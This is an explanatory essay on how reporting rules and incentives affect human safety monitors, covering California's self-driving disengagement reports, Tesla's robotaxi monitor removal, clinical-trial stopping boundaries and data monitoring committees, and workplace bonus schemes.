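The definition left companies a lot of discretion, because they had to decide whether safety had required a takeover. Suppose a driver takes the wheel of a drifting car, and a replay in simulation shows that the car would have corrected itself with a metre to spare. The company can reasonably leave that takeover out of its report. But a company that counts only simulated collisions will also leave out a takeover when the replay shows the car missing a parked van by a centimetre. The rule didn't set a margin, so two companies with identical cars and equally cautious drivers could publish very different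 figures.

The descriptions of causes also varied in quality. Consumer Watchdog, a US advocacy group, reported that the California DMV had made eight companies, including Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, clarify vague information in their 2017 reports. During an earlier rulemaking on driverless testing, the AAA motoring clubs asked the department to make companies' reporting more specific and consistent, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

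### How the counts became rankings

Companies presented the figures as evidence of progress. Automotive Fleet quotes Google's claim that one type of disengagement had fallen from one every 785 miles in late 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later. According to *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, Waymo later reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles and said the lower rate indicated that its cars were getting better at handling rare situations.

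Journalists could use the same figures to compare companies, as they did when they compared Waymo's California rate with Uber's performance after the Tempe crash. Developers kept most of their other data secret, so investors and anyone else who wanted to know which company was ahead had little other evidence. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, called the reports a reminder of how few measures of success there are for self-driving cars.

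### Two drivers, one system

Suppose two drivers each test the same software for 10,000 miles and meet 20 worrying situations. The cautious driver takes over in all 20 and records 500 miles per disengagement, while the tolerant driver takes over in five and records 2,000. Engineers would have to improve the software enough to eliminate 15 of the 20 situations before the cautious driver also recorded 2,000.

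The tolerant driver's score improves at once, but any resulting collisions may not happen for a long time. Suppose each of the 15 situations that this driver lets continue has a 1% chance of ending in a collision. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^15, or 86%, so the company will usually be able to publish a score four times better without having had a crash. If its whole fleet then drives a million miles in the same way, it should expect about 15 collisions.

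The company can also reach 2,000 by changing which takeovers it reports. Its driver takes control 20 times, and the company later reports only the five takeovers it decides were needed for safety. Outsiders see the same figure, but this driver has prevented the collisions that the tolerant driver risked. The discretion that made California's reports hard to compare could therefore protect drivers from pressure not to take over, provided they knew that needless takeovers would not count.

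The score can get worse even when a trial improves. Suppose the engineers halve the number of worrying situations to ten, and the company retrains its tolerant drivers to take over in every one. The score falls from 2,000 to 1,000, although both the software and the supervision have improved. Moving the test to rain or busier streets can also lower the score.

### Arguments against publishing the counts

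Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, calling comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because they create perverse incentives. He pointed out that he could look good by registering in California and never testing there. To look even better, he would drive many easy freeway miles in the state and do his real testing elsewhere.

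Smith's examples are about where a company tests, a choice that can distort a ranking without making any monitor hesitate to intervene. Brad Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, was more concerned about what happens on the road. He argued that the state was measuring the quality of prototypes when the public interest was in the safety of the tests, and that its measure pushed companies towards acts that might be unsafe. A prototype may be very poor and still be safe to test if its driver catches every mistake, but the disengagement rate makes that trial look worse than one with a better car and a reckless driver.

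Templeton acknowledged that companies will adapt to whatever a regulator measures. As an alternative, he suggested making a robot's crash cost two or three times as much as the same crash caused by a negligent human driver, at least in the early years. In the threshold model, tripling the cost of a missed intervention lowers a threshold of 1% to about 0.33%. But the company would pay the higher cost, and only after a crash, so monitors would step in earlier only if the company changed what it asked of them.

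Zhao and colleagues make a statistical objection, that the count reflects the driver's behaviour as well as the car's, which would apply even if nobody tried to improve the score. Together, the objections are much stronger against ranking companies by the rate than against collecting the reports.

### Arguments for keeping them

Before the change, the reports gave the public a rare view of these trials. In Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the group's John Simpson called them "the only way the public can find out". One company, Delphi, had reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles. Its stated reasons included construction zones, cyclists, poor lane markings and a failure to detect a traffic light. Those reasons were informative to people living where Delphi tested, even if the rate was useless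 for comparing Delphi with Google.

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (U.S. DOT, 2024) also used the descriptions in California's reports, to develop a first classification of the causes of disengagements as a step towards defining the crash problem for automated vehicles. This kind of study depends on companies describing causes honestly and consistently, but not on a low count being good. It benefits from cautious drivers, because they generate more cases to classify.

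Some public bodies also wanted to use disengagement rates. In its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (June 2025), the authority asked the state to include them in a minimum set of safety measures, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles. It wanted mileage broken down by place, type of road and time of day, which would partly answer Smith's complaint about easy freeway miles. It also objected to letting companies advance after 50,000 miles without meeting any performance standard. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 25 miles a day, would reach that total in 20 days.

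The authority went further and proposed that the state be required to take enforcement action when a company exceeded a set standard, with disengagements among the measures. A takeover could then bring a company closer to losing its permit, which is a much stronger reason to discourage takeovers than a poor ranking. Breaking the miles down by road would not help, because a cautious driver would still take over more often than a tolerant one on the same street.

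### What replaced the reports

The department's draft of April 2025 would have kept and expanded disengagement reporting. The car industry had already objected to the reporting in comments on an earlier draft. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) questioned whether disengagements were a valid way to assess safety and said that compiling a history of them would be burdensome. A later draft removed the requirement, and the state adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. The last annual reports, which California DMV (2026) released in February 2026, covered more than 9 million test miles. Nearly half of those were driverless, according to the California Assembly paper.

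The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Industry commenters had argued that many disengagements were discretionary or routine, and the department agreed. It wanted data that reflected the car's performance rather than "conservative safety practices". This is close to the critics' point that the old count treated a driver's caution as a fault in the car.

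In its explanation, the department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the rule's definition included only failures and takeovers that were necessary for safety. Companies may have reported more than they had to, or the department may have been thinking mainly of precautionary takeovers.

Under the new rules, companies report monthly on each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. If a driver takes over because a drift looks wrong but the system has not failed, the company does not have to report it. This removes much of the public penalty for a needless takeover.

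Companies still have discretion, though, because they decide what counts as a failure. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software wrongly predicted that Elaine Herzberg would travel along the next lane. A company could argue that software has not malfunctioned if it runs as designed but makes a bad prediction. If the department accepted that argument, the new reports would leave out dangerous mistakes that the old definition covered.

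Companies must also report collisions, miles driven, driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and hard braking during tests. A braking event counts if the car is in autonomous mode on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. If a monitor takes over before braking hard, the event apparently doesn't count, because the car is no longer in autonomous mode. A company that wants few braking events would then benefit from early takeovers, the reverse of the old incentive. But it could also lower its count by making its software brake more gently, and limits on how hard the software could brake made the Tempe crash worse.

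### Did the reports change how drivers behaved?

Nobody appears to have shown that California's reports made test drivers wait longer before taking over. Smith described what he could do to look good, and Templeton warned of what companies might do. The harm is inferred from the incentive, with support from experiments in which people become less willing to report danger when false alarms are penalized more heavily.

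Drivers' accounts provide little support for this particular cause. Chu and colleagues' interviewees in China said companies did not commonly appraise them on takeovers. Drivers in Tesla's Project Rodeo described pressure to wait before intervening, but engineers said this was to see what the software would do. Uber had an internal target for miles per intervention, but its effect on drivers is unknown. A company could pressure its drivers without any public report, so abolishing the reports may not remove the pressure.

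Researchers could use California's rule change to test whether the reports made drivers wait to take over. If they did, drivers there should have started taking over earlier after the change, with no similar shift among the same companies' drivers in Arizona or Texas. Researchers would need the companies' own logs, because the state no longer collects data on precautionary takeovers, the kind most likely to increase.

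### Tesla's removal of monitors

A company can also show progress by removing the human safety monitor. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It later offered rides without a monitor in Austin and expanded to other cities, including Dallas, Houston and Miami, Compton reports.

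Each takeover is evidence that a company isn't ready to remove its monitors. Managers who are about to announce the removal therefore have a reason to hope for few takeovers, even if they never publish the number. Monitors may have the opposite interest, since every justified takeover shows that the company still needs them, and a successful trial may end their jobs. Moving monitors out of the test car and into a following car or a remote control room would keep some human oversight, but they would have less time or fewer ways to intervene.

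The news outlets Electrek and Fortune (2026) estimated the crash rate while monitors were aboard by combining the crashes Tesla reported to the federal regulator with the mileage it gave investors.

| Period from launch | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Tesla's first mileage disclosure | 250,000 | 4 | 62,500 | Electrek |
| To November 2025 | About 500,000 | 9 | About 55,000 | Electrek |
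| To mid-January 2026 | About 800,000 | 14 | About 57,000 | Fortune |

The mileage is uncertain. Fortune put the total at 700,000 miles through November, while Electrek had read about 500,000 from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. If Electrek was right and the fleet added another 100,000 miles by mid-January, the 14 crashes amount to one every 43,000 miles. Chance adds to the uncertainty. Even if the fleet drove 800,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate runs from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

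How to compare these figures with human driving is also disputed. Electrek used a rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes Tesla's rate about nine times higher. Adding an estimate of crashes not reported to the police raises the human rate to one every 200,000 miles, which makes Tesla's rate about three and a half times higher. The second comparison is fairer because Tesla's reports include minor incidents, such as hitting a fixed object at 8 mph, but it depends on a guess about how many minor crashes human drivers don't report. Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that it was not yet known whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

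Neither comparison shows how the cars would have performed without monitors. Electrek noted that there are no public data on how often Tesla's monitors prevented a crash. The software's own rate would be about one crash every 57,000 miles if they prevented none, and about one every 29,000 if they prevented 14. The number of prevented crashes would have been the most useful evidence for deciding whether to remove the monitors, but nobody outside Tesla could check it.

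Tesla then began to report miles without monitors. In July 2026 it claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 such miles. "Notable" was Tesla's own category, and the company said that any reported incidents involved others hitting its stationary cars. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla announced on 3 September that the total had passed one million. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) notes that the previous update had come only six weeks before.

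Tesla's first robotaxi safety report followed in October. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, says the robotaxis drove 4.99 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles) without an injury, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over the same distance.

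These figures are much better evidence than the July claim, because Tesla has less room to decide what counts as an injury or airbag deployment than what counts as a notable incident. If human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and the cars had none, the cars' rate is at most about a third of the human rate, at 95% confidence. For airbag deployments, the limit is about three-quarters. Both limits assume that Tesla's estimate for human drivers is right for the same streets and hours. The report also can't cover the whole service, because Electrek lists a July 2025 crash that caused a minor injury while monitors were still riding in the cars. The record without monitors may be better because the software improved, Tesla chose easier routes or the earlier figures included many trivial crashes.

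Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has treated miles driven as a measure of success. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he declared victory in October after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin in a single week. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. According to *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari), it was unclear whether the total included miles driven with monitors aboard or during testing before the service began.

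The earlier totals suggest that it may not have. The fleet added about 2.1 million miles in the 45 days to 18 October. Reaching a total of 10 million in the next 45 days would take another 6.9 million miles, or growth of about 20% a week, which is roughly the pace between July and October. But readers shouldn't have to work this out from press announcements, and a total that mixed the two kinds of mile would be useless for judging how the cars perform alone.

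A robotaxi may get human help even when there is no monitor in the car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and calculates that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles driven. Crash reports include only the interventions that accompanied a crash, so any crashes that remote operators prevented would be missing from the public record, as were those prevented by the monitors in the cars.

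## How clinical trials decide when to stop

In drug trials, as in trials of self-driving cars, stopping protects people but limits what researchers can learn. Medical researchers have been developing rules for managing this conflict since the 1960s. Most of the rules concern the trial as a whole and help researchers decide when to stop giving patients a treatment that seems harmful, or stop withholding one that seems to work.

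*Interim Monitoring* (University of Washington, 2023) describes a trial that compared the drug AZT with a placebo in pregnant women with HIV. The researchers planned to include 636 mothers and their infants. When they knew the HIV status of 363 infants, 40 in the placebo group had the virus, compared with 13 in the AZT group. Continuing the trial would probably lead to more infections in the placebo group, but stopping it would leave doctors knowing less about the drug's side effects and the size of its benefit. Researchers have obligations to the patients already in a trial, to those about to join and to everyone the results will later affect, and Applied Clinical Trials notes that these obligations sometimes conflict. The researchers stopped the AZT trial early and offered the drug to the women on placebo.

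### Why repeated looks need a correction

Researchers usually judge the strength of a result by its p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A trial of a useless treatment therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive if the researchers test the results only once.

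If researchers test the results several times as the data come in, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they are more likely to get a false positive than if they test once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that five equally spaced tests raise the false-positive rate to about 14%, ten to 19% and twenty to 25%. The rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. Five tests on separate sets of patients would give a rate of 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. The rate for repeated tests is lower because each test includes the patients from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree.

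Early results are also unstable. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of a treatment that did nothing. When each group had 143 patients, 45 in one and 29 in the other had a good outcome, a difference of 16, with a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial the difference was still 16, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.212.

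### Three stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary sets a stricter standard at each look to keep the overall false-positive rate at or near 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the following p-value thresholds for a trial with five equally spaced looks.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
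| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary applies the same threshold at every look at the data. This makes it relatively easy to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end must meet a much stricter standard than 0.05. To make up for this, researchers need more patients. In one example, a trial that would need 168 patients with a single test needs up to 200 with five looks. According to the University of Washington lecture, Pocock recommends against using the boundary.

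The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires very strong evidence at every look before the last, which uses the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. It is simple and works whatever the timing of the looks, but a drug can miss the boundary at one look and then pass at the last on weaker evidence. For example, a drug with a p-value of 0.002 at the fourth of five looks misses the boundary. If its advantage then shrinks and the p-value rises to 0.04, it passes at the fifth.

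The O'Brien–Fleming boundary avoids this problem. It uses the z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). At look *i* of five, the z-score must reach

*z* = 4.562/√*i*,

which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. This is equivalent to requiring the treatment's accumulated lead to reach the same height at every look, so a lead that was too small at the fourth look can't shrink and still be large enough at the fifth.

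The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires fewer patients than Pocock's if the trial runs to the end, but more on average if the treatment works. In a design with three looks, O'Brien–Fleming raises the maximum number of patients by about 2% and Pocock by 15%. If the treatment is as effective as the researchers hoped, a trial using O'Brien–Fleming needs 20% fewer patients on average than one without early looks, and a trial using Pocock needs 28% fewer. Most researchers seem to prefer O'Brien–Fleming. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that 27 of the 44 trials that reported their boundaries used it or a close imitation. Another 24 trials did not report their boundary.

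The choice of boundary can change a trial's conclusion. Pocock used a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma as an example, supposing that the researchers had planned five looks at the data. At the third look, the two combinations had performed almost equally well. By the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other (p ≈ 0.039). This p-value is above Pocock's threshold of 0.0158, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. The result would have passed under either of the other boundaries, so researchers who chose a boundary after seeing the data could have chosen which conclusion to report.

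### Alpha spending

Real looks are rarely equally spaced, because a committee meets on a fixed date and patients don't fall ill on schedule. Alpha spending deals with this by treating the permitted false-positive rate, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget. Before the trial, the researchers choose a formula for how much of the budget they may have spent by the time they have a given fraction *t* of the planned data. The most popular formula imitates O'Brien–Fleming. For a budget of 2.5%, counting only false findings of benefit, it is

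*α*(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√*t*)],

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*.

In the University of Washington's example, a trial is due to end after 200 deaths. The first look comes after 58 deaths, when *t* is 0.29 and the formula allows a total false-positive risk of 0.003%. The trial may stop then if the z-score is at least 4.00. At the second look, after 110 deaths, the total allowed risk is 0.25% and the boundary is 2.81. The final look uses the rest of the allowed risk, with a boundary of 1.97, almost the same as the 1.96 that a single test would require. If the second look had come after 120 deaths, the researchers would have put that number into the formula instead.

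Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial in Brazil that used this method with a less strict threshold for early looks. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients to test whether mechanically removing the clot reduced disability. At the first look, with results from 174 patients, the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure, and the p-value of 0.004 was below the stopping boundary of 0.0125. The researchers stopped enrolling, but 221 patients had joined by then. With all of them included, the odds were 2.28 times as high.

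Researchers may also stop a trial for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it continues. A trial of intensive glucose control after strokes stopped for this reason after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. About 21% of patients in each group had recovered well. Futility boundaries are often advisory. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating stopping boundaries in general as guides, because a committee should also consider everything else it knows about the trial.

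### Why harm needs less proof

Boundaries for harm are often easier to cross than boundaries for benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the plan for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, set both kinds for looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. Stopping for benefit required z-scores of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36, while stopping for harm required 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36. At the first look, the committee could act on an excess of serious side effects that chance would produce about nine times in 1,000, but it could act on a benefit only if chance would produce it less than once in 100,000 times.

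The plan's explanation is that the trial did not aim to prove the drugs harmful. Doctors need strong evidence before giving a new drug to many people, but a reasonable suspicion is enough for them to decline to use it. The threshold model of a monitor's decision follows the same logic.

Stopping a trial for harm does not always require less evidence than stopping it for benefit. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, generally supports a lower standard of proof for harm. But it adds that when a drug also seems to be working, a committee may need a more precise estimate of the harm to weigh the two. The researchers who planned *CONFIRM*, a trial of the drug nivolumab for mesothelioma, required a p-value below 0.001 for both benefit and harm because they wanted any finding to be convincing enough to change how other doctors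 treated patients.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first checked that a drug reduced each patient's irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

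In April 1989, the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. The investigators' final count, published in 1991, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), after an average of ten months. A simple comparison of these rates gives a z-score of about 4.0. A benefit with a z-score that large would have crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at any of five looks except the first.

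A doctor treating a single patient could hardly have discovered this. The drug visibly improved the patient's heartbeat, and if a patient with a damaged heart then died, the death would not have been surprising. The harm became clear only when someone compared deaths among hundreds of patients who took the drugs with deaths in a similar group who did not.

### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee makes this comparison while a trial is running. It is independent of the trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. It reviews the interim results and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The idea dates from 1967, when a report to the US National Heart Institute argued that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its emerging results.

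A committee usually has three to nine outside experts and meets once or twice a year, according to the University of Washington lecture. Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease or experts in running trials. The FDA recommends including a statistician and considering an ethicist for unusually risky trials. Apart from payment for this work, members should have no continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong opinions about the treatment are usually unsuitable too.

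The sponsor may see how many patients have joined or dropped out, but generally not how the treatment groups compare. FDA considers a comparison unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B. An independent statistician prepares the comparison, and the committee discusses it in a closed session. This secrecy protects the trial from people's reactions to incomplete results. A doctor who hears that one drug is slightly ahead might hesitate to enrol patients who could be assigned to the other. Pocock warned in 1978 that interesting but inconclusive differences were especially likely to affect investigators' behaviour.

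The sponsor makes the final decision. Sponsors almost always accept the committee's recommendation, according to the University of Washington lecture. The sponsor still has considerable power, because it usually appoints and pays the committee's members and may draft the charter that sets out their duties.

Current guidance also lets sponsors decide whether to have a data monitoring committee. US rules require one only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent, although FDA strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness. FDA's draft guidance is not yet in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. ICH, the international body that coordinates drug regulators' technical standards, says in its guideline on good clinical practice that a sponsor "may consider" a committee. If the sponsor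 sets one up, its members should have relevant expertise, have their conflicts of interest managed, follow written procedures and document their decisions. ICH has also drafted a guideline on trials whose design can change partway through. Under that draft, sponsors should submit records of the committee's deliberations after the trial, according to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*.

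A committee may be too slow for a short trial. FDA says that convening one may be impractical and of little value if patients join quickly and follow-up is brief. When such a trial needs oversight, FDA suggests planned pauses, for example before raising the dose, or an independent monitor who can act sooner.

### Do early stops exaggerate benefits?

A boundary limits how often a useless treatment appears to work, but it doesn't ensure an accurate estimate of a good treatment's benefit. A trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this exaggeration by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 medical questions that had not.

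For each question, Bassler and colleagues calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it. The relative risk in trials stopped early was on average 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the relative risk was 0.8 (a 20% reduction) in the trials that weren't stopped early, it would typically be about 0.57 (a 43% reduction) in a trial that was. The gap was largest when the stopped trials recorded fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap once the number of events was taken into account.

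Statisticians replied that this comparison overstates the bias. When chance helps some trials cross the boundary, the results of the remaining trials understate the benefit on average, so comparing the two groups adds one error to the other. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation in which the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations and each trial allowed ten looks at the data. The average estimate was 0.53 in trials that crossed the boundary, about 1.5 times the true effect, and 0.23 in trials that never crossed it. Someone who used the second group as the standard would conclude that the first had exaggerated the effect 2.3 times.

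Bassler and colleagues' own secondary analysis supports the objection. It compared the stopped trials with all trials on the same question, including the stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. At that ratio, a true relative risk of 0.8 would appear as 0.68 in a stopped trial, a 32% reduction in risk instead of 20%. This comparison may understate the exaggeration when a stopped trial supplies much of the combined data, because the trial is then partly compared with itself. Early stopping therefore seems to exaggerate benefits, especially in small trials, but probably by less than 0.71 suggests.

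### When the sponsor has other reasons to stop

A sponsor can also end a trial for reasons unrelated to patients. The CONVINCE trial compared verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with two older drugs. HealthDay's *A promising blood pressure trial cut short* reports that the trial stopped after Pharmacia acquired its sponsor, G.D. Searle, in April 2000. The sponsor cited only "commercial reasons" for stopping, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

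One of the investigators, Black, told HealthDay that the trial had been within a few events of showing that verapamil was better. Patients taking verapamil had 18% fewer heart attacks but 15% more strokes. The result might have faded if the trial had continued, as early results often do, so stopping it may not have hidden a better treatment. But patients had accepted the risks of a trial that ended without a clear answer. Drummond Rennie, a professor of medicine, called the decision "incredibly stupid as well as unethical".

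Commercial interests could also encourage a company to stop a trial as soon as a drug looks good, because the company can apply for approval sooner. I.M. Matters (2009) describes a review of 25 cancer trials that had stopped early for benefit. Companies used more than 85% of those stopped in a three-year period to seek FDA approval, which the reviewers took as a sign of commercial motives. This is weak evidence, because companies run many trials to win approval and would use the results whether or not the trial stopped early. In a 2005 editorial, Pocock advised sponsors seeking approval not to stop early without overwhelming evidence, since regulators need to know about a drug's safety as well as its benefits.

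An independent committee can keep a trial's sponsor from reacting to interim results by withholding them, but it can't make the sponsor keep paying for the trial.

### Stopping a trial and stopping one action

Three features of these rules could be useful in trials of AI systems. Researchers write the criteria for stopping before they see the results, when nobody knows which criteria would favour the sponsor. They ask people with no stake in the outcome to judge the evidence. They also plan for the information they will lose if the trial stops early. A trial with five looks at the data may include 19% more patients than it would otherwise need, so the researchers have already allowed for an early stop. By contrast, a company that has planned only for uninterrupted miles can see a safety driver's takeover as an unexpected loss.

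But a committee decides whether to stop a whole trial, usually with weeks to prepare and data from hundreds of patients, while a safety driver decides whether to stop one action, based on a single case and, as in the Tempe crash, with only a few seconds to act. A committee couldn't help in that time, and a driver can't use a p-value to judge whether the car is about to hit someone.

The two also detect different dangers. The FDA notes that a single case of some rare reactions, such as a sudden loss of white blood cells, can be enough to suggest that a drug caused it. Heart attacks among older patients suggest a problem only when patients taking the drug have more of them than a comparison group. Similarly, a driver can see that the car is heading for a cyclist, but can't see that new software has raised the rate of minor collisions by 20%. Detecting that increase requires comparing data from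 many cars with data from similar driving under the old software.

A monitor's closest counterpart in medicine is the doctor treating a patient in a trial. In many trials, the doctor doesn't know which treatment the patient is receiving. ICH says that, from the start of the trial, the doctor must be able to find out in an emergency "without undue delay and hindrance". The doctor must promptly document any premature unblinding and explain it to the sponsor. This may be a nuisance, but the doctor doesn't need the sponsor's permission to act.

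Researchers also normally count patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they didn't receive that treatment. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes a trial that compared surgery with medicine for angina, a kind of chest pain. Counted this way, 5.3% of patients assigned to surgery and 7.8% of those assigned to medicine died within two years, a difference that could easily be chance. When the analysis left out everyone who had received the other treatment, the rates were 4.1% and 8.4%, and the difference became statistically significant. Six of the 26 patients assigned to surgery who received medicine instead had died, possibly because some were too ill for an operation. Leaving them out made surgery look better, much as leaving out takeovers can make a car look safer.

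The correction for repeated looks should not apply to individual interventions. It makes early stopping harder because a committee that stops a trial usually draws a conclusion about the treatment, and a false one could affect thousands of patients. A driver who takes the wheel only ends one stretch of automated driving, without drawing such a conclusion. Drivers who make hundreds of decisions per shift will have many false alarms, but requiring stronger evidence each time would lead to more missed interventions, which do much more harm. The people who review the fleet's results should apply the correction instead. If they tested for a change in the crash rate about once a week for a year, at the 5% level and without any correction, they would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding one when nothing had changed.

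## Evidence from workplaces where stopping costs output

A data monitoring committee loses nothing when it recommends stopping a drug trial, but in most workplaces the people who can interrupt the work lose something by doing so. An operator who shuts down a nuclear reactor stops it producing electricity, and a pilot who abandons a landing arrives late. Factory workers who report an injury may cost their colleagues a bonus for an injury-free year. Researchers and regulators have much more data on these decisions than on safety drivers' decisions, but few of their studies isolate the effect of incentives.

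### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A company testing cars can easily count the miles a driver covers without interruption, but it can hardly measure how carefully the driver watches the road and judges doubtful situations. It can therefore base the driver's pay on mileage but not on how carefully the driver works.

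Suppose a driver puts *m* units of effort into covering miles and *s* units into safety. Before any bonus, the driver's satisfaction with the job, in dollars, is

6(*m* + *s*) − ½(*m*² + *s*² + *ms*).

The first part is the satisfaction of doing both tasks well, and the second is the strain. The *ms* term in the second part means that working harder at one task makes work on the other more tiring. With no bonus, the driver does best by putting 4 units of effort into each.

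Now the company pays a bonus of $3 for each unit of effort on miles. The driver's best choice becomes 8 units on miles and 2 on safety. Total effort rises from 8 to 10, but effort on safety falls from 4 to 2, even though the company still wants it and does not penalize it.

Whether the bonus is worth paying depends on the value of the neglected task. Suppose a unit of effort on miles is worth $3 to the company and a unit on safety is worth $8. The $3 bonus then reduces the value of the driver's work from $44 to $40, even before subtracting the driver's pay. If safety effort is worth $*v* a unit, the best bonus for the company and the driver together is 3 − *v*/2 dollars. That comes to $3 if safety effort is worth nothing, $1 if it is worth $4, and zero if it is worth $6. A company can therefore do best with a flat wage even if it measures miles perfectly and its drivers respond strongly to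 bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom present this as an advantage of their model, because it explains fixed wages where simpler theories would predict incentive pay.

In the threshold model of a monitor's decision, a driver waits because a needless takeover would leave them worse off. In the two-task model, the company can create this disincentive without intending to. If it pays for uninterrupted miles, each takeover loses the driver some money, even if the company promises never to reprimand anyone for taking over.

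The result depends on drivers taking some care without being paid for it, out of pride or fear of injury. A driver who didn't would neglect safety on a flat wage too. It also depends on the tasks competing for effort. If watching the road closely also helped the driver cover more miles, a bonus for miles would increase both. The companies that employ test drivers seem to have avoided the crudest version of the problem. Uber's bonus criteria left out mileage, and the Chinese companies that appraised drivers on mileage gave more weight to accidents.

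### Bonuses for low injury counts

Many employers reward workers for a low number of injuries, which workers can achieve by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined whether these schemes lead workers to hide injuries. GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of US manufacturers had such schemes in 2010, and that 14% had schemes that rewarded behaviour such as pointing out hazards.

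Several experts GAO interviewed thought that rewards for low injury counts could discourage reporting, especially when an injury is easy to hide and the reward is large. They expected a stronger effect when a whole team loses its reward because of one injury. If 20 people each stand to receive $100 for a year without a reported injury, someone who reports a cut hand gives up $100 but costs their colleagues $1,900. The worker may care more about the colleagues' reaction than about losing the $100.

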